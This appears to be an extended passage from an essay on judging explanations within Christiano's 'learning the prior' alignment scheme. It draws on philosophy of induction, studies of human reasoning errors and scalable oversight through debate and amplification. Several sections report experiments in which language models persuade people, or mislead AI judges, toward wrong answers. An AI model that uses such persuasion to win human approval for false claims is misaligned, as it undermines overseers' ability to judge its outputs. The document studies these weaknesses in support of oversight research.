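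The common reply that people can see green without consulting a calendar is true, but it is a fact about human eyes and doesn't explain why unexamined emeralds should also be green. A long enough record can outweigh the choice of language, as with universal priors, but only when the explanations fit the record differently, and here they fit equally well.

The husky example has the same problem and is less contrived. In a language of pixel values, the snow rule is very short, while "large, fluffy and wolf-like" would take many pages. In English each rule takes one line, because the reader already knows what a wolf is. So description length alone doesn't favor the sensible rule, and much of what a human prior contributes is a vocabulary in which that rule is short.

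Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*, the idea that people should favour words that have been used in many past predictions. "Green" has been used in many more than "grue". *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (Cambridge University Press, online 2022) argues that this answer is inadequate too. One difficulty is that "grue" would have had an equally good record if people had used it. Another is that useful new concepts start with no history, which would be a problem for an evaluator whose AI system has found a pattern nobody has a word for.

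### The best of the explanations on offer

When scientists judge that a hypothesis would explain the evidence better than its competitors, they often infer that it is true, usually without counting bits. Philosophers call this *inference to the best explanation*. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, gives the example of an astronomer who infers that a star is moving away because this would explain why its light has shifted towards the red.

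Lipton distinguishes two senses of "best" here. The *likeliest* explanation is the one that is most probably correct, and the *loveliest* is the one that would provide the most understanding if it were correct. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely to be right, but it isn't lovely, because it explains almost nothing. Lipton thinks the principle is interesting only if "best" means loveliest, since telling scientists to infer the likeliest explanation doesn't help them work out which one that is. He claims that scientists use loveliness as a guide to what is likely.

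Lipton suggests that qualities such as scope, precision, a mechanism, unification and simplicity may make an explanation lovely. He adds that good explanations account for contrasts. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why childbed fever was far more common in one of his hospital's maternity wards than in the other. Bad air over the whole district could not explain the difference. Medical students who came straight from autopsies could, because they examined women only in the ward with more fever. The same explanation accounted for the fall in cases after Semmelweis made the students disinfect their hands.

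An evaluator who uses this list in Christiano's scheme risks double counting. An explanation already gets credit for precise, correct predictions in the fit term, so if she also considers it more plausible because it is precise, she rewards its precision twice. Precision should usually lower her plausibility judgement, since a more definite claim has more ways to be false. Mechanism and unification are better candidates for the prior, at least to the extent that the world runs on shared mechanisms. Lipton admits that he can't explain in general why the explanation that offers the deepest understanding should also be the most likely, and suggests that the success of any other method of induction would be just as mysterious.

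The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made the best-known objection in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). People can only compare explanations that somebody has thought of, and the winner may be the best of a bad lot. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, stress in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997) that the objection would hold even if the best possible explanation were always true, because people would still need a reason to think that somebody had come up with it.

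This objection applies directly to the score, which only compares explanations on the search's own list and does not measure how likely the list is to contain the right one. If that probability is only 20 per cent, and the winner has 99 per cent of the probability on the list, then the winner has slightly less than a 20 per cent chance of being right.

Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, sorts the replies by whether they accept that the rule of inference has to change. Some philosophers say it doesn't, because every method chooses among the hypotheses that somebody has considered. That seems right as a defence of this method, but it doesn't help a forecaster whose list of hypotheses is bad. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, would change the rule to allow the inference only once a person has certain justified beliefs about *all* the easily available explanations,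 which tends to happen late in an inquiry. Lipton likewise requires the winner to be "sufficiently good", though he says it is hard to specify how good.

A computer search should help because it can go through far more candidates than a committee can, but it can only consider explanations that its language can express. A pattern in the winning explanation's mistakes is a warning sign, because a better explanation would presumably account for the pattern. The absence of a pattern is weaker evidence in the explanation's favor, since every rule that fits the huskies on snow would also show no pattern.

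### Explanations that are hard to vary

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, rejects much of this way of thinking. *Book Review*, a summary of his *The Beginning of Infinity*, says his ideal explanation accounts for observations and is *hard to vary*. Deutsch uses the seasons as an example. In a Greek myth, winter comes because a goddess grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. One could replace the goddess, the grief or the daughter and explain winter equally well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is hard to vary. A different tilt would predict the wrong day lengths, and the tilt also requires the southern hemisphere to have summer when the north has winter.

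Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, calls an explanation bad if it seems not to account for what it is meant to explain, seems to conflict with otherwise good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. He adds that researchers never test the overwhelming majority of theories consistent with the evidence, because they have already rejected them as bad explanations.

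Deutsch thinks this adds something to simplicity, because "the gods did it" is very simple and also useless. But description length and fit together already count against such explanations. An explanation that suits every outcome has to spread its probability over all of them. "A spirit chose how the coin would land" gives each sequence of ten flips a probability of 1/1024, which is no better than a fair coin. Adding the exact sequence that the spirit wanted gains nothing, for the same reason that listing known labels gains nothing.

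Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the connection exact. They call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

$$\log P(D \mid Z) - k(Z)$$

where $k(Z)$ measures complexity. In other words, no small edit improves the balance between fit and complexity. If $k(Z)$ is the negative logarithm of the prior, this is the same quantity that Christiano's search maximises. So on their reading, Deutsch's demand introduces no new quantity. It is also weaker than the search, because an explanation can beat all its near neighbours and still do much worse than a rival with which it has nothing in common.

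One early reader of Barnes's write-up saw no way, even in theory, to give a probability to a long conjunction of big claims, since the claims may interact in complicated ways. The answer was that the evaluator mostly has to judge whether a change makes the explanation more or less plausible. Deutsch's test is useful here because she can ask what would go wrong if she replaced a part of the explanation. If nothing would, the part is unnecessary and she should mark the explanation down for it.

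Deutsch would object to putting his criterion into a formula like this. In his view, theories don't have probabilities, and results that agree with a theory don't support it. He also thinks a good explanation may be less true than a bad one, because how good it is depends on what else people know at the time. His view conflicts with Christiano's scheme, which has nothing to add up unless explanations have probabilities. An evaluator can use the editing test without agreeing with Deutsch about this.

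### Data foretold and data fitted

Every past case in Christiano's scheme helps select the explanation. Many scientists would trust an explanation more if it had correctly predicted some of those cases before anyone used them. Philosophers call the use of known data to build a theory *accommodation*, and contrast it with *prediction*. Early writers commonly distinguished the two by date (Dellsén 2025, *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*). If we distinguish them by use instead, an old observation counts as a prediction as long as nobody used it to build the theory.

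People care whether a scientist predicted her data or only accommodated them, even though Bayes' rule seems to make the distinction irrelevant, because the fit term doesn't depend on who thought of the explanation or when. *State of the field* discusses a scientist who lies about which she did, and quotes a comparison of such lies with fabricating results. If accommodation gave as much support as prediction, it would be hard to see what she gained by lying.

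Hitchcock and Sober propose in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a fault only when the theorist's methods fail to guard against *overfitting*, fitting the accidents of a particular set of data along with the real pattern. For example, a theorist who chooses the coin's bias after seeing the flips can always fit them at least as well as the true bias does, but part of that fit is luck. On average, fitting one adjustable number to past data makes the fit to those data roughly half a nat better than the true value's, and the fit to the same amount of new data roughly half a nat worse.

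The Akaike Information Criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models, therefore deducts one nat for each adjustable number. With six heads, this turns the fitted bias's lead of 0.2 nats into a deficit of 0.8. With nine heads, the lead shrinks from 3.7 nats to 2.7. A theorist who makes such a correction has guarded against overfitting, even though she used all the data. To other people, a successful prediction is a sign that she balanced simplicity against fit, but they need that sign much less if they can inspect her method directly.

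This seems to me the right way round for a forecaster, with some reservations that the evidence from neural networks makes necessary.

Sterkenburg and colleagues describe networks that fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well. *What is overfitting* (2021) observes that this is puzzling only to people who expect simpler models to generalise better. Dellsén goes further and finds an advantage in accommodation, which means fitting an explanation to data already collected, because researchers who collect the data first have no announced prediction that would give them a motive to manipulate the data.

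A computer search greatly increases the danger of overfitting because it tries so many candidates. Suppose the true explanation gives every answer its real probability. The chance that a particular wrong explanation fits the record at least $K$ times better is then at most $1/K$. But among a million wrong explanations, one could easily fit nearly a million times better than the true one by luck alone, an advantage of almost 13.8 nats.

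The prior protects against this if the million candidates share a fixed amount of plausibility, so that each gets about a millionth of it. It fails if the evaluator judges each candidate separately and finds it a tenth as plausible as the true explanation. Together the candidates would then be 100,000 times as plausible as the truth, which she surely doesn't believe. She probably won't notice the inconsistency if she only compares two explanations at a time.

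### When the true explanation looks absurd

All these standards depend on what seems reasonable to somebody, and some true theories have seemed absurd to capable people. Many doctors dismissed Semmelweis's advice about washing hands. Einstein never accepted quantum mechanics, with its irreducible chance, as the full story, although its predictions have held up extremely well.

Opinions differ even more about what quantum mechanics means. In Hugh Everett's version, every possible result of a measurement happens, and different instances of the observer see different results. Deutsch defends this version, but notes that Karl Popper, whose account of science he largely follows, rejected it. *Do we really understand quantum mechanics?* grants that Everett's approach makes the theory simpler and more pleasing, but asks whether we should picture the universe as constantly branching at a fantastic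 rate. Everett's version is simpler but conflicts with common sense, so an evaluator would have to decide whether to trust simplicity or common sense.

These examples are somewhat selective, because people remember the absurd ideas that turned out to be true and forget the others. Deutsch mentions an experiment in which neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Nobody found a good explanation that involved new laws of physics, and a badly attached optical cable turned out to have caused the result. Physicists who thought a faulty cable was more likely than a failure of relativity were right to think so.

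Defenders of Christiano's scheme reply that no available prior is better than the considered judgement of a person with good AI help. If she decides a network's prior is better on some subject, she can adopt it. This is a fair answer to anyone who proposes a different source of priors, but the best available prior could still be a bad one.

Evidence can overcome a low prior, and the amount needed is easy to calculate. An explanation that the evaluator considers a million times less plausible than its rival needs 13.8 nats of extra fit to become equally plausible, and 18.4 to become 100 times more plausible. The table shows how many cases this takes on average when the rival treats each yes-or-no outcome as a coin flip and the unlikely explanation correctly gives one answer a 90 or a 60 per cent chance.

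| Initial odds against | Extra fit to draw level | Cases needed at 90 per cent | Cases needed at 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 6.9 nats | about 19 | about 340 |
| 1 million to 1 | 13.8 nats | about 38 | about 690 |
| 1 billion to 1 | 20.7 nats | about 56 | about 1,030 |

Precise predictions overcome low initial odds even faster. If a theory correctly places a measurement within one ten-thousandth of the range its rival allows, it gains 9.2 nats, so two such measurements more than make up for odds of a million to one against it. This helps explain how physicists could accept a theory as strange as quantum mechanics within a few years.

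An evaluator who finds an explanation ridiculous should give it a very low probability, but never zero, because a probability of zero stays at zero however well the explanation fits the data. But if the strange explanation and the sensible one disagree only about things nobody can check, such as what Alice is thinking, no data can change the odds between them.

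## Where human judgement of explanations goes wrong

Christiano's scheme depends on people's judgements of plausibility and fit. Psychologists have studied judgements like these since the 1970s, and some of the mistakes they have found go in the same direction in most people. Random mistakes would do less harm, because they would partly cancel out across many judges.

### Details that make a story more convincing

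Adding a detail to a claim can never make it more probable, because the bare claim is true whenever the detailed one is. People often judge the detailed version more probable anyway, which psychologists call the conjunction error. In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman tested whether it affects forecasts by asking 245 students about events in the coming year. Half estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood together.

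Experts did no better. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, estimated the probability of one of two scenarios for 1983. One group gave a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average probability of 0.14 per cent. The other group gave a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension 0.47 per cent. Adding the invasion raised plausibility by 1.2 nats, the unit of Christiano's score, when it should have lowered it. If the forecasters expected an invasion in half of all such suspensions, for example, the longer scenario should have scored 0.7 nats below the shorter one, making the total error about 1.9 nats.

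The second group may not have made a logical error. A forecaster who had not thought of Poland might reasonably raise her estimate after reading about it, in which case the first group just lacked imagination. But this can't explain the errors people make when they see both versions together. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable than the first, yet 58 per cent chose it. When the age belonged to an unrelated Mr G., the error rate fell to 29 per cent among 90 people, so the link between age and heart attacks seems to cause much of the error. Christiano's evaluators also compare explanations in pairs, and one explanation will often be the same as the other with a plausible cause added.

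Some critics reply that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary speech, so people may be answering a different question. Tversky and Kahneman had already run a version that avoided the word. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 if a chosen sequence came up during 20 rolls. The sequence red-green-red-red-red is a better bet than the same sequence with an extra green in front, because the shorter one comes up whenever the longer one does. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer one, presumably because its share of greens looked more like the die's.

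Tversky and Kahneman also write that adding a motive tends to make an action seem more probable if the motive explains the action well, seems fairly likely in itself, and does not come to mind at once. A good explanation of past cases often contains such causes, which makes this error hard to avoid.

Several pages of economic assumptions form a long conjunction. Twenty independent claims, each 90 per cent likely, have only a 12 per cent chance of all being true. A reader may well find the twentieth claim reassuring because it fits with the other nineteen, even though adding it lowers the chance that all of them are true.

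### Feeling that one understands

People also overestimate how well they understand things. Rozenblit and Keil showed this in 2002 in experiments that *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they wrote their explanations. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals.

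According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, easy access to search engines and AI may increase the illusion of understanding, because people feel they know what they could look up. The illusion may also grow when people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one.

One possible cause, discussed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, and may feel fully informed without knowing anything about radio waves. An evaluator could easily make the same mistake with a chapter on household debt. She finds it clear because she knows what it is for, and she doesn't notice that she can't tell what it implies until she has to forecast a particular year.

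Only the fit half of Christiano's score gives some protection against this, because it makes her work out what the explanation implies about one case after another. She can judge an explanation plausible without ever using it.

### The same facts, different predictions

The way an explanation presents its facts can also change what people predict from it. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, used invented plants, animals and artefacts. One was the narp, a speckled plant. A gene called XP2 causes the speckles, which attract butterflies that help to pollinate the plant. All 484 participants in the second experiment learned both the cause and the function of each item's feature. The researchers then said "so now you know why" and repeated the fact about the gene to some participants and the fact about the butterflies to others.

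Participants then learned another detail, such as that a narp's speckles are very dense, and judged whether it would hold for other speckled plants. Those who had heard the explanation about butterflies were more willing to extend the detail to a plant whose speckles also attract butterflies but come from a different gene. Their average rating was 6.07 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.69 for those who had heard about the gene. Emphasising the gene had no significant effect on predictions about plants that shared it.

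This is a small effect and isn't necessarily an error, since nobody knows what narps are like. But the evaluator's probability for an answer, $P(y \mid x, Z)$, seems to depend on the wording of $Z$ as well as its content. Two documents with the same facts could get different scores on past cases and lead to different forecasts about new ones. Anyone testing an explanation on people should therefore test the text the forecasters will read.

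### When an AI system writes the explanation

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training language models on human approval could make their answers more convincing without making them more correct. Researchers have since studied more closely what an explanation adds to an answer. Most of their experiments use *rationales*, which are given together with the answer they support, so the results are better evidence of how people judge plausibility than of how people predict from an explanation.

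Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI system. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent, and with incorrect answers from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. Agreement with incorrect answers started higher because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, and this left less room for it to rise. Participants rated the quality of the justification at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so on these questions the explanations gave them almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

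*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that people followed an AI system significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation with its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone, but they were no more accurate. The 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everybody saw the AI system's prediction, and some also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Reliance on incorrect predictions rose as much as reliance on correct ones, and sometimes more. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The extremely persuasive style didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because it sounded exaggerated.

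Explanations can also help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People got 48.5 per cent right when they saw only the AI system's answer, and 72.5 per cent when they also saw an explanation from a language model. The system alone got 60 per cent. With the explanation, people accepted more of the system's correct answers and rejected more of its wrong ones. Explanations probably helped here because everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page, so a reader can check each step of the argument, whereas a table of a student's habits doesn't show whether the student passed. If this is right, explanations help most where the reader can check them, and Christiano's worry is about forecasts that nobody can check.

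In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied whether people learned the correct answers. Students discussed five reasoning questions with a language model, which argued as persuasively as it could for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time with some students and for a wrong answer every time with others. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 95 per cent of the students for whom it had always been right and 61 per cent of those for whom it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students never learned the answers, and the figures were 90 and 89 per cent.

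The students felt unsure about those last questions, so they had little reason to resist. A third experiment, with 420 students, ended with the question each student had answered correctly and with the most confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, a model with a perfect record talked 67 per cent of students out of the right answer, compared with 21 per cent for a model with a record of errors. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent. Argument also made a difference, since conversations succeeded 42 per cent of the time across all conditions, compared with 17 per cent for a bare message stating the wrong answer.

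People were somewhat sensitive to the truth. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, which concerned a question they felt sure about, models won 84 per cent of disagreements when arguing for a correct answer and 57 per cent when arguing for a false one. Knowing something about the subject evidently helps, but an evaluator who needs an explanation because the record is too large to read will often lack that knowledge.

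### Many claims, true or not

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June, compared AI systems with people who persuade professionally or competitively. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI system or another person, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes.

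Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of this advantage to volume. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

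Political opinions differ from plausibility judgements, and among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But evaluators in Christiano's scheme would judge an explanation straight after reading it, and a search could easily give them a document packed with claims.

Using AI systems as judges may not solve the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models that marked answers as right or wrong. When a wrong answer came with a plausible explanation, the models rejected it about 13 percentage points less often. An ordinary explanation misled them about as much as one written to persuade. Among answers they had already called "definitely incorrect", the models accepted between 36 and 39 per cent once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10 per cent when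 the added explanation offered no support for the answer.

### Why a search makes this worse

When evaluators misjudge a single explanation, the error is moderate and can go in either direction. A search looks for the explanation they rate highest, and an explanation can be rated highly because it is good or because evaluators overrate it. The search can therefore favour overrated explanations even if nobody intends to mislead. *Artificial Influence* (2023) compares an AI system that produces many responses and picks the most persuasive one to a politician with a team of speechwriters.

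Suppose all the candidates are equally plausible and judges' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 nats, so that a typical judgement is wrong by a factor of about seven. The highest-rated candidate is then overrated on average by the following amounts.

| Candidates judged | Overrating of the winner | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | none |
| 10 | 3.1 nats | about 20 |
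| 1,000 | 6.5 nats | about 650 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 nats | about 17,000 |

In the husky example, the evaluator considered the sensible rule 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule, a lead of 6.9 nats. With errors of this size, a search through about 2,000 worthless variations on the snow rule would find one that looked as plausible as the sensible rule.

Real candidates differ in merit, so a search also finds better explanations. If true plausibility varies as much as the errors do, half of the top-rated candidate's lead over the average candidate is real and half is error. Among a million candidates, each half is about 6.9 nats, so the evaluator still overestimates the
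plausibility of a better-than-average explanation by a factor of about 1,000. Error makes up more of the lead if a few explanations are enormously overrated, because a long search tends to find those.

This adds to the overfitting described earlier, where a wrong explanation fits the record by luck. More past cases reduce overfitting, but they don't help when people overrate a claim that has no effect on the fit. The fresh human judgements in Barnes's procedure don't help either, because they correct the network's errors in imitating people, not the people's own errors.

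Using more judges reduces some errors. If sixteen people judge every explanation independently, averaging their ratings cuts the standard deviation from 2 nats to 0.5, and the winner among a million equal candidates is overrated by only 2.4 nats. Another method, which takes fewer judgements, is to show the winner to a new group of people after the search has finished, since the search can't have selected for their personal quirks. But neither method removes errors that most people share. If everybody finds a story more plausible with an invasion in it, the new group will too, and a search can keep adding such details. Tversky and Kahneman tested only short additions, so it is unclear how much more plausible a search could make a story by adding many.

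### Asking better questions

Small changes to a question can prevent many conjunction errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had heart attacks, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second group. The error rate fell to 31 per cent when students first estimated how many men were over 55. It fell to 25 per cent when the question asked about numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11 per cent with both changes. An evaluator could do something similar by judging an explanation's main claims separately before judging the whole, and by imagining 100 cases and asking in how many every claim would hold. This helps keep the estimate for the whole explanation from exceeding the estimate for any single claim, though the estimates may still be poor.

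Another remedy is to show people rival explanations. Someone who reads a single coherent story may take its coherence as a sign of truth. This is harder to do after reading a second story that is just as coherent but predicts something different. The dice experiment provides some evidence that comparison helps. Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 other students one argument that the shorter sequence must occur whenever the longer one does, and another that the longer sequence is the better choice because its colours better match the die. Of these students, 76 per cent chose the correct argument. The same approach worked much less well with a description of a woman called Linda, whom many people thought more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The answers about Mr F. also suggest that comparison doesn't always work. It seems to work when people can see exactly where the rivals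 differ. Debate relies on the same idea and gives each AI system a reason to point out the other's weaknesses.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts the remedies for overreliance on AI into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system, for example through explanations. The experiment by Kim and colleagues supports the first approach. Links to sources lowered agreement with incorrect answers from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent and raised agreement with correct ones from 67.2 to 73.4 per cent, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. The links mostly led to accurate and relevant pages, which real systems don't always provide. People also agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7 per cent, against 83.3 per cent when it was consistent).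 But only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not added them deliberately. A search for plausible explanations would presumably remove such contradictions without making the explanations any truer.

### The simulation test

A more direct check is to see whether people can use the explanation. In a *simulation test*, researchers set aside some past cases before the search begins. They give a person the explanation and the question from one of these cases, without the answer or any AI system's prediction, and she writes down a probability for each possible answer. A second group does the same without the explanation. If the first group gives the correct answers a probability of 0.8 on average and the second gives them 0.6, the explanation has contributed something. The second group is necessary because people already know what a husky looks like and could do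 well with a useless document. (In interpretability research, people often predict what a *model* will answer, mistakes included, which tests whether the explanation describes the model.)

This test resembles the half of Christiano's score that measures fit, but it uses cases the search has never used, and people instead of the network that imitates them. It also hides the answer, so a pleasant rationale can't make that answer seem more credible. For similar reasons, Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends preregistration, in which scientists commit to their predictions and methods in advance. He argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, so researchers need tools that show the limits of their understanding.

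The evidence for the test is mostly indirect. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their opinion of their own understanding after they had to write an explanation, and the students in Jones and colleagues' study learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they saw the right answers. Both results suggest that people judge an explanation better after they use it and see how well it worked. But better understanding doesn't always change decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier study by Martens and colleagues in which written stories greatly improved people's scores on a test of how well they understood a model's reasoning, but had no effect on how often their decisions agreed with the model's.

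Passing the test shows that people can predict cases like the ones set aside. The snow rule would pass if the photographs set aside all showed huskies on snow, and it might beat the sensible rule. The test also doesn't detect false claims that make no difference to the predictions. If an account of past recessions includes an invented political motive, but the forecasts depend only on interest rates and debt, readers will predict equally well with or without the motive.

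A failed prediction is also ambiguous, because the explanation may be wrong or the reader may be unable to work out its consequences. Most people given the equations of quantum mechanics would predict an experiment's result badly, even though the equations are right. The test may need a trained reader, or an AI assistant to work out the consequences, before its result is much evidence of whether the explanation is true.

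Researchers can also spoil the test by repeating it. If they send each failed explanation back to the search and test the next one on the same set-aside cases, they will eventually find one that passes by luck. The search is then fitting those cases too, so the researchers need new ones for the test.

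## Explanations too large for a person to read

Christiano thought an explanation might have to be as large as a library to let people match a neural network's forecasts, because a few pages of notes would not be enough. No evaluator can read that much before making a forecast.

In his 2020 proposal, two capable AI systems argue in front of her about one case, assuming that everything in the library is true. Each quotes the few passages that help its side, and she decides between them while understanding almost nothing else in the library.

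### Unpacking the library one step at a time

The text could be many orders of magnitude larger than the forecasting network, too large to store. Christiano therefore wanted another network to hold the explanation *implicitly*, which means that it produces any part of the text on request, but the complete text never exists. In the simplest version, this network receives a number, such as 48 billion, and outputs the word at that position in a text trillions of words long.

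He thought flat text was unlikely to work because it could make the network's job too hard, so he preferred a tree. The tree starts with one complex object, which the network relates to slightly simpler objects, and it repeats this until the pieces are simple enough for a person to read. The network only has to unpack one step at a time. If every object breaks into ten, any of a trillion readable pieces can be reached in twelve steps. The search for a good explanation would then adjust a short string of numbers that determines which library the network unpacks.

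### Two ways to consult it

*Amplification* lets a person split a question into parts and hand them to AI assistants. To find out whether unemployment will rise, she might ask one assistant what the library implies about interest rates and another what it implies about household debt, then combine the replies. Engineers train a network to imitate her combined answers. Copies of that network become her assistants in the next round, so she can take on harder questions, and the process repeats. Each copy can work on a smaller chunk of a large explanation.

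The other method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. Barnes told Filan that debate and amplification are closely related. Both aim to produce an overseer who knows everything the model knows, and debate is a fairly efficient way to do that.

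Debate is efficient because it follows only the disputed branch of an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value, then that one step inside it goes wrong, then that the step relies on a different version of some outside code. The judge only has to look up the version number.

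In theory, debate greatly reduces how much a judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation made of simple logical steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a single step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location of that step and checks it. For a calculation of $s$ steps, she reads at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, which is about 43 bits for a trillion steps. However, the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest one can always find the faulty step.

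### Whether the lessons fit into a small core

About a year after the proposal, a reader asked Christiano whether it assumed that the lessons of past data compress into a small core, as the movements of the planets compress into the laws of physics. A person could read such a core and apply it herself. If the explanation is huge, she needs AI assistants to consult it, and those assistants are trained networks too. The reader worried that the assistants would learn their job on past cases and then generalize to new cases according to their own inductive bias, which the scheme was meant to prevent.

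Christiano replied that engineers should never train the assistants on past cases and then run them on new ones. Engineers can instead train separate assistants for each pool of questions, or train one set on both pools. This is possible because the assistants learn from human judgements, and people can judge a new case before anyone knows its outcome.

The reader then asked why an assisted person needs an explanation at all, since she could consult the record directly. Christiano answered that she would still have to decide how to use the record, and do so at least as well as machine learning does. The reader found this compelling but not decisive. A compact explanation, if one exists, also saves work, because people distill the record once instead of for every question.

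Christiano thought the assumption about compression was right. A trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are already a compressed version of the past data, and an explanation only has to match that compression. He therefore expected the explanation to be about as large as the weights.

That is small compared with the record but still a lot for a person to read. A network with a billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up as much space as roughly 3,300 books of 100,000 words, which would take nine years to read at a book a day. By then Christiano had moved away from his original picture of an explanation much larger than a network. For the time being he considered only an evaluator with plenty of time to study the explanation, and he expected that extending this to people with limited time would be straightforward.

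That expectation looks optimistic for the plausibility half of the score.

### Why judging the whole is harder than using a part

A prediction about one case usually needs only a small part of the explanation. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that a person labelling a photograph of a dog needs only the descriptions of similar-looking dogs. She also takes those descriptions as given, so quoting them is enough to show her what the explanation implies.

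An explanation's plausibility depends on all of its statements. The most direct reading of $\text{Prior}(Z)$ is the probability that every statement in $Z$ is true, so one certainly false statement anywhere in $Z$ makes it zero. Quoting a statement helps the evaluator little here, because they still have to judge whether it is true.

Suppose an explanation contains 1,000 independent statements, and the evaluator is 99 per cent sure of each. The probability that all of them are true is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. The search only compares explanations, so a low probability is not a problem by itself. Each extra statement of this kind lowers the score by 0.01 nats, so it is worth including if it improves the total fit by more than that.

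But the statements may not be independent. If all 1,000 are true or false together, the probability of the whole is 0.99, which is about 23,000 times the probability if they are independent. So the evaluator can judge each statement correctly and still be wrong about the whole by 10 nats, more than the 6.9-nat lead she gave the wolf-like rule over the snow rule.

Irving's *Learning the smooth prior* discusses this problem in the most detail. It was written in 2021 and published the following year with comments by two other alignment researchers, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger. Shah thought ordinary debate could handle the problem. In his example, one debater claims that an explanation has probability $10^{-30}$, with $10^{-13}$ for the first half and $10^{-17}$ for the second half given the first. The opponent claims $10^{-24}$, because it gives the second half $10^{-11}$. They agree about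 the first half, so they split the second, and keep splitting the disputed part until it is a single sentence. Even with a trillion sentences, this takes only about 40 splits.

The splitting is exact, but the final question is still hard because the judge has to decide how probable "a husky is a type of dog" is given every other statement in the explanation. Shah's debater answers 0.99, arguing that none of the other statements matter. Irving objected that this protocol seems to assume that a person can work out the probability of the whole explanation from judgements about one or two statements at a time. Shah replied that the rest of the explanation is just a large document that debaters can quote from, as they could in any debate. Irving thought that even if people can check a debate about one question, they may not be able to check a debate about another. Neither of them could say what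 the debate would look like, and Irving took this as evidence that a suitable protocol may not exist, or may take work to find.

Irving's argument seems stronger in this exchange. No quotation can establish that nothing else in the library matters. An opponent can refute that claim with one relevant passage, but only after finding it.

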